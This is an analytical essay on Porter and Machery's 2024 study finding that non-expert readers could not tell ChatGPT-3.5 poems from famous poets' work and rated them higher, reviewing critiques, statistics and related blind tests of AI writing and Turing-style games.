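# Porter and Machery's AI poetry study and what it shows about judging AI capability

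## What Porter and Machery tested and what they found

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* is a November 2024 study in *Scientific Reports* by Brian Porter, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science there. Earlier evidence indicated that readers could identify poems by GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, unless a person had first chosen the best ones. Porter and Machery found that this no longer held for ChatGPT-3.5, an early and long superseded version of OpenAI's chatbot. Their readers were wrong slightly more often than right about whether a person or the chatbot had written a poem, and they rated the chatbot's poems higher than those of famous poets.

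The study has two experiments, one on telling the poems apart and one on rating them. Both included a blind test, in which the judges did not know who or what wrote each poem. The judges were mostly non-expert readers, people without training in poetry.

### The earlier GPT-2 tests

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse and had it generate several continuations at a time. For one group of judges, they agreed on the best continuation and used that. For another group, they drew one at random. They called the random draw "human out of the loop", meaning that no person selects or edits the output before readers see it. Porter and Machery adopted the term.

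Each judge saw ten pairs, a real poem beside a GPT-2 poem with the same opening, and stood to earn €0.50 for spotting which was which. Against the hand-picked poems judges got 5.37 pairs right out of ten, which is not reliably better than tossing a coin. Against the random ones they got 6.55. They also liked the human poems better: a separate group preferred them in 64.9% of pairs, and telling people which poem was which made no difference to that. (An earlier round had been kinder to the machine. There a smaller GPT-2, again with hand-picked output, competed with amateurs who wrote on the spot. Judges were right 50.2% of the time and still preferred the amateurs in 57% of pairs.)

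Porter and Machery expected ChatGPT-3.5's unselected poems to be at least as good as GPT-2's selected ones, so they predicted that readers would be unable to tell the ChatGPT-3.5 poems from human-written ones.

### Telling the poems apart

For the first experiment, Porter and Machery chose ten poets who wrote in English, from Geoffrey Chaucer in the fourteenth century to Dorothea Lasky, the only one still living. The other eight were William Shakespeare, the seventeenth-century Samuel Butler, Lord Byron, T.S. Eliot and four Americans, Walt Whitman, Emily Dickinson, Sylvia Plath and Allen Ginsberg. The researchers took five poems by each from a website called My Poetic Side, skipping the ten most popular there and anything of thirty lines or more. Their whole prompt to ChatGPT-3.5 was to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet, and they kept the first five results without choosing among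 them.

Porter and Machery recruited 1,634 participants in the United States through Prolific, a service for paid online studies. Each participant was randomly assigned one poet and read ten poems in random order, five by that poet and five AI imitations. After each poem, they said whether they thought a human or an AI had written it and how confident they were, and they could add a reason.

Readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments. This is only slightly below 50%, but with that many judgments, luck is not a plausible explanation. Since everyone read five poems of each kind, the result means that readers called the imitations human about 7 percentage points more often than the real poems. Porter and Machery also fitted a model that allows for some poems looking more human than others. It gave an odds ratio of 0.758, meaning that the odds of readers taking a real poem for human were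 about three quarters of the odds for an imitation. Porter and Machery use "more human than human" to describe this pattern, in which judges call a machine's works human more often than people's works. Other researchers had already found it with AI-made faces and paintings. The five poems that readers least often called human were all by real poets, and four of the five they most often called human were by ChatGPT.

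Readers barely agreed with one another, though. Fleiss's kappa was 0.005, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Porter and Machery conclude that people were at least partly answering at random, with a slight shared tendency to answer wrongly. So "more human than human" describes the average over thousands of judgments and is a very poor guide to how any one reader will judge any one poem.

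The drop from the 65.5% that Köbis and Mossink found may not be entirely due to better AI. Their judges compared two poems side by side, knew that exactly one was human, and earned money for answering correctly. The Pittsburgh participants judged one poem at a time for a flat $1.75, which is a harder task with a weaker incentive. But difficulty pushes accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so it can't explain why participants did worse than chance.

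Regular readers of poetry, people who liked it and people who had taken a poetry course were no more accurate than the other participants, and more confident people were wrong slightly more often. Having seen one of the poems before raised the odds of a correct answer by 6%. The only other predictor of better guessing was identifying as non-binary or third gender, but at most about thirty participants did, and this looks like the kind of result one gets by putting many variables into one model. The experiment shows that a bit more exposure to poetry makes no difference, but it does not show how experts would do. Of the participants, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, so fewer than 160 read it more often, and 66.8% were not familiar at all with the poet they were assigned. The study did not specifically recruit critics, editors or poets.

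Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, went through all hundred poems in the study. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) reports that one of the five "Chaucer imitations" is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing. One Byron imitation begins with a line of Byron's, and one Dickinson imitation begins with a whole stanza of Dickinson's. The psychologist Keith Holyoak called ChatGPT a "quasi-plagiarist" in a comment reported in Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* A participant who recognised the *Canterbury Tales* and answered "human" was marked wrong. This has little effect on the headline figure, because only about one participant in ten drew Chaucer and the poem accounts for roughly 1% of the judgments. If every one of those participants had answered "human", rescoring them would raise overall accuracy from 46.6%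 to 47.6%.

### Rating the poems

For the second experiment, Porter and Machery recruited 696 new participants and drew ten of the hundred poems at random, one for each poet, with five by the poets themselves and five by ChatGPT. Every participant read the same ten poems and scored each from 1 to 7 on fourteen qualities: overall quality, rhythm, imagery and sound; how moving, profound, witty, lyrical, inspiring, beautiful, meaningful and original it was; and how well it conveyed a theme and a mood.

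The groups differed in the information they got about authorship. One group read that human poets had written all ten poems, and another that an AI had generated all ten. The remaining group, in what Porter and Machery call the told-nothing condition, got no information and had to guess each poem's authorship after rating it.

Averaged over all three groups, the AI poems were rated 1.05 points higher on overall quality, and each of the five scored higher than every one of the five real poems. The gap was largest for rhythm, at 1.17 points, and negligible for originality, at 0.06. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, used the public data to look only at the 230 people who were told nothing about who wrote the poems. These readers rated the quality of the AI poems 5.30 on average and the real ones 4.18. As in the first experiment, they were more likely to think the AI poems were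 human, calling 61% of them human and 55% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 47.3%.

The readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems still had reason to suspect AI. Chen and colleagues note that the consent page described the study as being about perceptions of authorship in poetry, and from the second poem onwards these readers knew that a question about AI was coming. Their suspicion did not visibly lower the AI poems' ratings.

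The label effect, the change in ratings caused by telling readers who or what wrote a work, went the other way. Whatever the true source, the group who thought everything was by AI rated overall quality 0.81 points lower than the group who thought everything was by human poets. Chen and colleagues get the same 0.81, with a standard error of 0.09, using a method that allows for some people rating all ten poems more generously or harshly than others, so the figure is reliable. However, it combines the effects of human authorship and fame, because the "human" label included a poet's name. Someone who read a poem under Sylvia Plath's name learned both that a person had written it and that the person was famous.

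### Five poems against five

The headline gaps come from simple tests that compare two averages and treat every rating as independent. The comparison of AI with human poems therefore counts 6,960 independent ratings. The ratings are not independent, because one person's ten ratings all reflect that person's tastes, and the 696 ratings of the same Eliot poem all depend on the qualities of that poem. As evidence of whether a poem's source matters, the ratings are closer to ten observations than to seven thousand.

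Porter and Machery also ran mixed models, which give each reader and each poem its own baseline, to avoid counting one poem 696 times over. They called a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, where most psychologists accept 0.05, and called anything between the two "suggestive". The AI poems' lead was significant on nine of the fourteen qualities, suggestive on four, and neither on originality (p = 0.125). The label effect was significant on twelve qualities and suggestive on "inspiring" and "witty". The label effect is smaller in points but has stronger statistical support, because Porter and Machery could vary the label across hundreds of people but could vary authorship only across ten poems.

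A cruder check also gives decent evidence that something separates these two sets of poems. If a poem's source had nothing to do with its score and the ten poems fell in random order, the five AI poems would take the top five places only once in 252 times.

It is harder to tell what caused the gap in ratings, because Porter and Machery used one poem per poet, so no poet was represented by both a real poem and an imitation. Chen and colleagues list the real poems as being by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the imitations were of the other five poets. The ratings therefore compare poems such as ChatGPT's imitation of Whitman, on the beauty of nature, and Eliot's satire on the readers of a Boston newspaper, which differ in period and subject as well as in who wrote them. The guessing experiment avoids this problem because it used five real poems and five imitations for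 each of ten poets. The one-point gap in ratings describes these ten poems well but is a weak estimate for ChatGPT-3.5's poetry in general.

### What the authors had predicted

Porter and Machery preregistered both experiments, filing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data. They expected participants to guess authorship at chance, but accuracy was slightly below that. They correctly predicted that labeling a poem as AI-generated would lower its ratings. They also expected a poem's true author to make no difference to its ratings, but the ratings differed by a full point. Finally, they predicted that experience with poetry would not matter. This was largely true for guessing authorship, although they classed the model they used to check it as exploratory.

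The two failed predictions make the study more credible. Porter and Machery had stated in writing that they expected neither the AI nor the human poets to come out ahead, so they were not trying to show that a machine could beat Shakespeare.

The analyses relating readers' guesses to a poem's length and rhyme, and to the ratings, were not planned in this way. The paper's explanation of the errors, that readers took their liking for a poem as a sign of a human author, relies on these exploratory analyses. Porter and Machery also report that they simplified their planned statistical models after finding that the data could not support such complex models.

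### Jen Benka's objections

In December 2024 the poet Jen Benka, a former head of the Academy of American Poets, attacked the study in Literary Hub. Her complaint is partly about what poetry is for and partly about the study's design. Readers can compare the second part with what Porter and Machery did and wrote.

Benka objects to the choice of poets. All ten are white, seven were born before 1900, and each has a distinctive style that might be easy for a machine to mimic. Porter and Machery say only that they aimed for a wide range of genres, styles and periods. Their claim about periods is reasonable, since Chaucer and Lasky are six centuries apart. The worry about mimicry seems misplaced. Smithsonian magazine repeats Porter's remark that Dickinson sometimes breaks a rhyme scheme on purpose and that ChatGPT's imitations of her never did. Davis, who thinks the AI poems are dreadful, finds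 that only the Shakespeare imitations match the form of the poet's own work. Davis has a better objection to the list, which is that these poets, with the possible exception of Chaucer, did not write for mass appeal, and that Longfellow, Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker might have fared better with the same readers.

Benka points out in Literary Hub that the anonymous owners of the website Porter and Machery name as their source of poems do not guarantee that its contents are free of errors. Lasky's poems are not on the site, and Porter and Machery neither name another source nor explain the omission. Still, a second-rate website would undermine the results only if it had supplied corrupt texts, and Benka gives no example of one. The rule of skipping each poet's ten most popular poems may matter more. It makes sense for the guessing experiment, because a reader who recognises a poem knows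 the answer. (Davis recognised two of the Eliot poems and none of the others, including Shakespeare's sonnets.) But it also means that the poets competed in the ratings without their best-known poems.

Rhyme was not one of the fourteen scales on which participants rated the poems. It had a separate question with three possible answers ("no", "yes, but badly" and "yes, it rhymes well"), and Porter and Machery drew the other qualities from a textbook's advice on how to explicate a poem. Benka argues that rhyme was the only specific formal feature participants assessed, and that it could have tilted the results towards ChatGPT. Rhyme could still have affected the ratings on the scales, because the imitations rhymed far more often than the real poems and a reader who enjoys rhyme can reward it under "rhythm" or "sound". Scores on the fourteen qualities were also closely correlated, with an average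 correlation of 0.77, so a lead on thirteen of them is far from thirteen separate findings. Much of that lead is probably one general impression that participants reported repeatedly.

Porter and Machery attribute the label effect to a mismatch between what readers expect of AI and what it can do. Benka suggests it could instead reflect a wish for "a human guide", another being behind the words, in which case the lower ratings are not an error of judgment. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations. It had no group who were told that an unknown person had written the poems. Such a group would at least have separated the value of a human author from the value of a famous one.

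## How readers decided who wrote a poem, and where they went wrong

Porter and Machery's readers guessed wrong slightly more often than right. The researchers attribute this to a shared but misleading heuristic, a rule of thumb for making quick judgments.

Porter and Machery argue that people who seldom read poetry enjoy ChatGPT-3.5's poems more than the real ones because the AI poems are easier to understand. These readers expect to prefer poems by people, they say, so they conclude that a person wrote the poems they enjoy and that the ones that baffle them are nonsense produced by a machine. Even Davis calls their explanation of why readers preferred the AI poems "clearly right". The evidence is better for some steps of the argument than for others.

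### Easy poems and human authors

The evidence about difficulty comes mostly from the explanations participants gave for their guesses. Participants wrote "doesn't make sense", or something close to it, about real poems 144 times and about AI poems 29 times. The imbalance is large, but Chen and colleagues count 5,238 explanations, so such phrases appear in only about 3% of them. Some of the complaints may also have little to do with poetic complexity. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in the original Middle English, as Davis notes, and a modern reader may well find that senseless.

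Readers who complained of incoherence did mostly blame a machine. Chen and colleagues searched the explanations for words and phrases about errors and inconsistency, including "doesn't make sense", and found that only 26% of the answers they accompanied were "human". When an explanation praised a poem's beauty, emotion or meaning, the answer was "human" 90% of the time. When it called the poem generic, boring or soulless, the figure was 7%. (Keyword searches are crude. This one counted "AI is not that expressive" as a complaint about the poem, when the reader meant it as a reason for answering "human".)

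Porter and Machery used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike, to reduce their fourteen rating scales to four composites. One of these, Atmosphere, mainly reflects a poem's imagery and how well it conveys a theme and a mood. It is their closest measure of how easy a poem is to understand, which they didn't ask readers to rate. In the told-nothing condition, where readers rated each poem and then guessed its author, Atmosphere was the best predictor of a "human" answer. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of that answer by about 1.75. The composites for emotional quality and creativity had smaller effects, which Porter and Machery call only "suggestive". They report no such effect for rhythm and sound, although the AI poems had their biggest lead in rhythm.

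The composites also account for the bias towards calling AI poems human. In a model without them, the odds of a "human" answer were about two thirds as high for a human-written poem as for an AI poem. With them, the odds were about 1.27 times as high for the human-written poem, a difference too uncertain to count even as suggestive (p = 0.093). So when a reader rated two poems equally, there was no sign that they were more likely to call the AI poem human. This is good evidence that the errors are related to how much people liked the poems. It is weaker evidence that they are related to how easy the poems were to understand, since a poem can convey a mood vividly and still be hard to follow.

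### The rhyme cue

Rhyme could have helped readers identify the AI poems, since 89% of them rhymed on every line, compared with 40% of the human poems. Yet readers may have taken rhyme as a sign of a human author. In Porter and Machery's model of the guessing experiment, the odds of a "human" answer were about 23% higher for a poem that rhymed throughout, a result they class as only "suggestive" (p = 0.016). Longer poems also drew slightly more "human" answers, although the human and AI poems did not differ significantly in average length. Porter and Machery suggest that readers thought AI was bad at rhyming and at writing at length.

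Readers misused rhyme only a little, if at all. Someone who called every fully rhyming poem AI and every other poem human would have been right about 75% of the time, and someone who did the reverse about 25%. Actual readers were right 46.6% of the time, much closer to the 50% expected from ignoring rhyme than to the 25% expected from always following it in the wrong direction. Formal features such as rhyme and length, together with the true author, explained less than 2% of the variation in their answers. In the rating experiment, the four composites and the true author explained about 15%.

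The same clue appeared in Czech poetry written by a later model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) had the model add a stanza to existing Czech poems. They then showed 126 Czech speakers a mixture of its stanzas and the poets' own, never both versions of the same stanza. The contemporary poems mostly did not rhyme, but GPT-4.5's additions often did. Readers noticed this and rated the AI stanzas as rhyming more. But they correctly judged whether a poet or AI had written a contemporary stanza only 40.2% of the time, and across the whole experiment their ratings of rhyme did not predict whether they were right.

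### How well a simple rule sorts the poems

Davis wrote a rule for sorting the poems in the guessing experiment. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB, and to a human otherwise. With one supposed imitation left out because it is really a passage of Chaucer, the rule classifies 43 of 49 AI poems and 44 of 50 real ones correctly. The real poems it misclassifies are Shakespeare's five sonnets and one poem by Ginsberg.

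One can compare the rule with the readers by using sensitivity, or d-prime, which measures how well a judge separates two sources, apart from any habit of favouring one answer. It needs two numbers: H, the share of human poems that the judge calls human, and F, the share of AI poems that the judge calls human. The function z turns each share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. Then

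d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A d-prime of zero means the judge did not separate the sources, and a negative value means they tended to get them the wrong way round. Readers in the told-nothing condition called 55% of the real poems and 61% of the AI poems human, so their d-prime was z(0.55) − z(0.61) = 0.13 − 0.28 = −0.15. Davis's rule has a d-prime of z(0.88) − z(0.122) = 1.175 + 1.165 = 2.34.

| Way of sorting | Real poems called human | AI poems called human | d-prime |
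|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, told-nothing condition | 55% | 61% | −0.15 |
| Call every fully rhyming poem AI | 60% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Davis's rule | 88% | 12% | 2.3 |

The readers' figures come from the ten poems in the rating experiment, and the other figures come from the full set of about a hundred. This makes little difference, since the guessing experiment used the full set and its accuracy of 46.6% implies a d-prime of about −0.17, assuming readers answered "human" roughly half the time.

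A bigger problem is that Davis wrote the rule after reading the poems, and a rule made to fit one collection will usually do worse on a new one. Davis did test it on the 702 poems in a 1987 anthology of poetry in English, and it correctly classed 85% of them as human. Using that figure for the real poems lowers d-prime only to 2.2. But Davis reports no similar test on new poems by ChatGPT, and the rule describes how one old model wrote when given one short prompt.

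The poems contained strong clues to who wrote them, but these didn't help readers as a group. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so a reader might notice that half the poems were in neat rhyming quatrains and still have no idea whether the machine had written that half. Some readers may even have separated the two kinds of poem well but swapped the labels, which an average over all readers would hide. Davis expects that readers would score very highly if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind.

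### Taking the easier text for the human one

The human and AI poems in Porter and Machery's study differed in much besides difficulty, so the study can't show that ease caused readers' errors. To test that, they could, for example, have given some readers an easy version of a poem and others a difficult version of the same poem.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 people 17 pairs of Czech prose passages of about 100 words each. A person wrote one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other. Participants said which passage was easier to read and then which one they thought a human had written. A randomly chosen group found out after every pair whether they were right, and the other group found out only at the end.

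Without feedback, participants tended to take the passage they found easier for the human one, which Milička and colleagues regard as a mistaken assumption. The odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the easier passage was the human one. With feedback, they were only about 3.4 times as high, and accuracy was 65.1% instead of 55.4%. The drop in reliance on ease is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it's probably real.

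This shows that people associate ease with human authorship, and that they rely on it less once they learn that it misleads them. It does not show that making a text easier would make it seem more human, because the researchers varied the feedback, not the texts. Asking about ease immediately before authorship may also have encouraged people to connect the two. The gain of ten percentage points is encouraging for Davis's guess about labelled examples but well short of a very high score, though GPT-4o's prose probably had no giveaway as obvious as ChatGPT-3.5's quatrains.

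### Whether liking comes before the guess

Chen and colleagues looked more closely at the link between liking a poem and guessing that a human wrote it, using the 230 readers in the told-nothing condition. To allow for people who call most things human and for poems that look human to everyone, they compared each answer with the same reader's other answers and with other readers' answers about the same poem. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on the seven-point quality scale. The figure was almost the same for AI poems (11.7) and real ones (11.4), and the link was at least as strong among readers who wrote poetry.

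These readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher, and liking alone should have led them to answer "human" roughly 13 percentage points more often for those poems. The actual difference was about 6 percentage points. Another factor seems to have reduced it, which fits the reversed gap in Porter and Machery's model. Perhaps readers had a faint sense of which poems were written by humans, but their enjoyment of the AI poems outweighed it. With only ten poems, the smaller difference could easily be luck.

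Chen and colleagues found a similar result with pictures. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or by AI, and then named a favourite. After the same kind of adjustment for person and picture, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The effect appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. Recognising famous paintings does not explain the gap, which was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

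It was also nearly as high among people who said they mainly looked for small errors, such as malformed hands (23.4), as among those who said they took good or creative art to be human (23.8). So if people were using liking as evidence, many of them probably didn't realise it.

The link has other possible explanations that Chen and colleagues cannot rule out. People may enjoy a work more because they already suspect that a person made it. The label effect shows that beliefs about authorship can change ratings, and it is similar in size to the link. Readers rated poems 0.81 points higher when told "human" rather than "AI", while readers who had to guess rated the poems they took for human 0.89 points higher than the ones they took for AI. If belief drives enjoyment, the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. This was true in the picture test, where the gap was 24.8 points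 for the most hostile group and 16.6 for the most favourable. But 16.6 points is still a lot for people with a high opinion of AI art. The poetry readers gave their ratings before their guesses, but they could have formed a suspicion while reading. People may also prefer to give consistent answers.

Another possibility is that some impression of the work, such as being able to follow it or sensing an intention behind it, makes readers both like it more and be more inclined to think a person made it. This is close to Porter and Machery's own account, but readers would not need to infer human authorship from their enjoyment. If they expect machines to write gibberish, a clear poem will seem human to them whether or not they enjoy it. Porter and Machery's data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

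Chen and colleagues propose an experiment based on older research on mood. People in a good mood report being more satisfied with their lives, but the effect fades if someone points out what caused the mood. Similarly, if readers treat their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a human wrote it, pointing out an incidental source of that enjoyment should weaken the link between enjoyment and their guesses, but it should make little difference if their belief about the author produces the enjoyment.

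### When liking misleads

Liking a poem is useful evidence that a person wrote it only if readers generally prefer human poems. If they prefer AI poems, it will mislead them, and if they like both about equally, it won't help them identify the author.

Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, found something similar to the last case with Japanese haiku. Each of 144 students at Japanese universities read twelve haiku, six by prize-winning humans and six by one of six AI models. They rated each haiku and said whether a human or an AI had written it. Overall, human and AI haiku got similar ratings. Accuracy was 49.3% for the sets containing haiku by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 50.3% for those with Google's Gemini 2.5, but 67.0% for those with a Japanese version of the older LLaMA-2. Each figure is based on only 288 answers, so small differences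 between models mean little.

The students' ratings of the haiku helped predict which ones they would call human, but not whether they would be right. Oddi and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is 0.5 for a prediction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC was 0.793 for predicting whether a student would call a haiku human and 0.505 for predicting whether the student would be right. Liking a haiku more was associated with higher odds of calling it human (an odds ratio of 1.72) and slightly lower odds of being right (0.83). After adjusting for liking and the other ratings, understandability had only a small effect on whether students called a haiku human. This suggests that liking a poem influences that judgment more than finding it easy to understand, at least for poems of three short lines.

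Marklová and colleagues tested readers on Czech contemporary poems and nonsense verse. Readers thought GPT-4.5's contemporary stanzas made much more sense than the poets' own (2.49 against 1.61 on a five-point scale), and did worse than chance at identifying who wrote them. For nonsense verse, the gap almost disappeared (1.80 against 1.71), and accuracy was 51.4%. Readers may have taken sense as a sign of a human author, which would explain this pattern. However, ratings of sense did not predict correct answers once the researchers controlled for liking, seriousness and the other ratings, and the two genres differ in many other ways. Marklová and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether disliking a stanza led readers to attribute it to AI or the reverse.

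Liking a work is also only one of several influences on whether people think a human made it. In the picture test, AI-made works were slightly over-represented among people's favourites, so assuming that the pictures they liked were human-made would have misled them slightly. They still judged about 60% of the pictures correctly.

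## What a blind test can show about an AI system's ability

Porter and Machery conclude that generative AI's abilities have outpaced people's expectations. Their experiments are better evidence about the expectations than about the abilities, because someone who expects gibberish from a machine will be surprised by any verse that makes sense, good or bad.

### Three conclusions and the evidence each needs

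The most modest conclusion is that these readers could not tell the AI poems from the human ones. This conclusion requires a reasonable sample of readers and poems, and accuracy no better than chance. The guessing experiment meets both conditions for Americans who seldom read poetry.

One group's failure to tell the AI poems from the human ones can't establish the stronger conclusion that the poems themselves are alike, because another group or method might succeed. Davis's sorting rule gets nearly nine in ten poems right from their stanzas and rhymes, which is enough to show that the poems in this study were not alike.

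Whether readers can tell ChatGPT-3.5's poems from the poets' is a separate question from whether the poems are equally good. Whitman and Dickinson are easy to tell apart, and that doesn't make either of them worse. Showing equal quality requires a standard of quality, judges who can apply it, and works that represent both sides fairly. The rating experiment used ten poems and judges who mostly did not read poetry.

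### Five questions to ask of any blind test

Porter and Machery's title describes AI poetry as "indistinguishable from human-written poetry" and "rated more favorably". Readers can judge how much of this the experiments support by asking five questions, preferably in this order.

1. Which model wrote the texts, and from what prompt? Here it was ChatGPT-3.5, from one line asking for a short poem in a named poet's style. "AI-generated poetry" means fifty such poems.
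2. How did the researchers choose the human works? They took short poems by ten famous poets and skipped each poet's most popular ones. The comparison is neither with the poets' best-known work nor with what an average living poet writes.
3. Who judged? Nine in ten participants in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year or less.
4. What did the judges know beforehand? In the guessing experiment they knew which poet ChatGPT was imitating, but the researchers gave them no labelled examples of its verse. "Indistinguishable" means indistinguishable without practice.
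5. What did the researchers ask? One group guessed "human" or "AI", and another scored ten poems on fourteen scales. "Rated more favorably" refers to those ten poems.

An accurate title for Porter and Machery's paper would say that people who seldom read poetry could not tell ChatGPT-3.5's short imitations from lesser-known poems by famous poets, and preferred five of the imitations to five of the poems. Davis finds the body of the article mostly judicious but calls its title misleading, along with the phrase "more human than human". Porter and Machery had put the phrase in scare quotes, but the Washington Post treated it as a serious claim.

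### Turing's test and what prompting does to it

The guessing experiment is a Turing-style test, which scores a machine by how often people take it, or its output, for human. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be the human, and then decides which is the person. Turing imagined the interrogator asking a sonnet's writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". Someone reading a finished poem can't ask questions, so the poem passes if nothing in it strikes that reader as wrong.

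*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an interactive blind test with 126 students and 158 online participants, in games of up to five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when its prompt gave it the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They picked it in only 36% when the prompt explained the game and the goal but gave no persona. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the rate was 56% with the persona and 38% without it.

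OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen ran a fifteen-minute version of their test, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked it as the human in 59% of 150 games, marginally above chance. Jones and Bergen did not test GPT-5 without the persona in these longer games.

The 73% result therefore measures GPT-4.5 with a particular prompt, which the researchers chose after trying five in a pilot study. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the pass, since every AI system needs some instruction and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 could imitate people, but someone who had tried only the plain prompt would have concluded that it couldn't. A bad result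 may therefore reflect poor instructions rather than a lack of ability. ChatGPT-3.5 may well have been capable of better poems than it produced with Porter and Machery's one-line prompt.

Bergen comments in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models seem better at appearing human than at working out how to do so. A later test suggests that this gap is closing. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write the imitator's prompt, which called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency. In the end, 17 of the 36 Finnish judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers still gave the model some help by telling it to match the length of the human's answers.

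Segersven and Henttonen point out that accuracy near chance can come from skilful imitation or from poor judging, and they found signs of poor judging. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human, and they were right in only two. Like the poetry readers, these judges had an outdated idea of what a machine would write.

A high score for seeming human also doesn't measure general ability. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators took it for the human in 23% of its games. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o, without a persona, was 21%. GPT-4o could do far more than ELIZA, but some interrogators chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, so a model that knows a great deal has to hide some of its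 knowledge to win.

### Davis's case that the poems are bad

Davis finds no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in the fifty ChatGPT poems, with one arguable exception, a tale about a greedy merchant who repents. The poems also use a narrow range of techniques. Excluding the copied passage of Chaucer, 47 of 49 are in iambic or trochaic metre, both of which alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 are in four-line stanzas. None alludes to literature or history. One Ginsberg imitation describes art as a beacon of hope "that helps us to cope and to cope". Davis does find that the poems loosely match the poets' moods, with celebratory Whitman imitations and pained Plath ones.

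ChatGPT copied some passages word for word from Chaucer, Dickinson and Byron. These passages barely affected the accuracy figure, but they matter more for a claim about creative ability, because a reader who admired them was admiring the original poet's work. They can't explain the ratings, because none of the five imitations in the rating experiment was of Chaucer or Dickinson, and the five contained at most one line copied from Byron.

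Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier, and calls a preference for a cheery, shallow poem perfectly reasonable. But Davis also thinks it is close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem is better than the imitation, and so disagrees with Porter and Machery about how much readers' preferences count.

One reply to Davis is that the preference itself shows an ability, even if it isn't the one critics care about. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote poems that people who seldom read poetry liked more than these poems by famous poets, which would matter to anyone selling verse to the general public. Davis also knew which poems were ChatGPT's. That doesn't affect the counts of metres and stanzas, but it might affect the judgment that the poems are banal, given how much the AI label lowered other readers' ratings.

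Readers judging poems without knowing who wrote them disagreed with critics long before AI. Davis recalls an experiment in I.A. Richards's *Practical Criticism* (1929), in which students commented on thirteen unattributed poems. According to George Orwell, they praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne. Perhaps the students were bad judges, or perhaps Donne's reputation normally leads readers to rate his poems more highly. We can't tell which from their comments alone. Having trained and untrained readers judge the same texts, with the authors hidden from both, helps separate the two explanations.

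### When trained and untrained readers judge the same texts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did this with prose. They had 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing imitate fifty celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better written or, in separate comparisons, the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

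The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen material. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of thirty living authors.

| Share choosing the AI excerpt | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary prompting | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, ordinary prompting | 29% | 51% |
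| Closer in style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

The shares for ordinary prompting are conversions from the published odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share choosing AI, that is

OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

The trained readers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13. Its square root is 0.36, which gives p = 0.36 / 1.36, or about 27%.

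Under ordinary prompting, the two groups had opposite preferences. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more about quality, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for the general readers. This suggests that they were applying some shared standard, although their programmes may have taught them part of it.

The trained readers preferred the AI's writing after fine-tuning, narrowly on quality (95% interval about 52% to 63%) and clearly on style. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of habits such as heavy use of clichés. The experts' earlier verdict therefore applied to GPT-4o and its contemporaries under ordinary prompting, and did not establish a limit on what such models could write. All three models are now well out of date.

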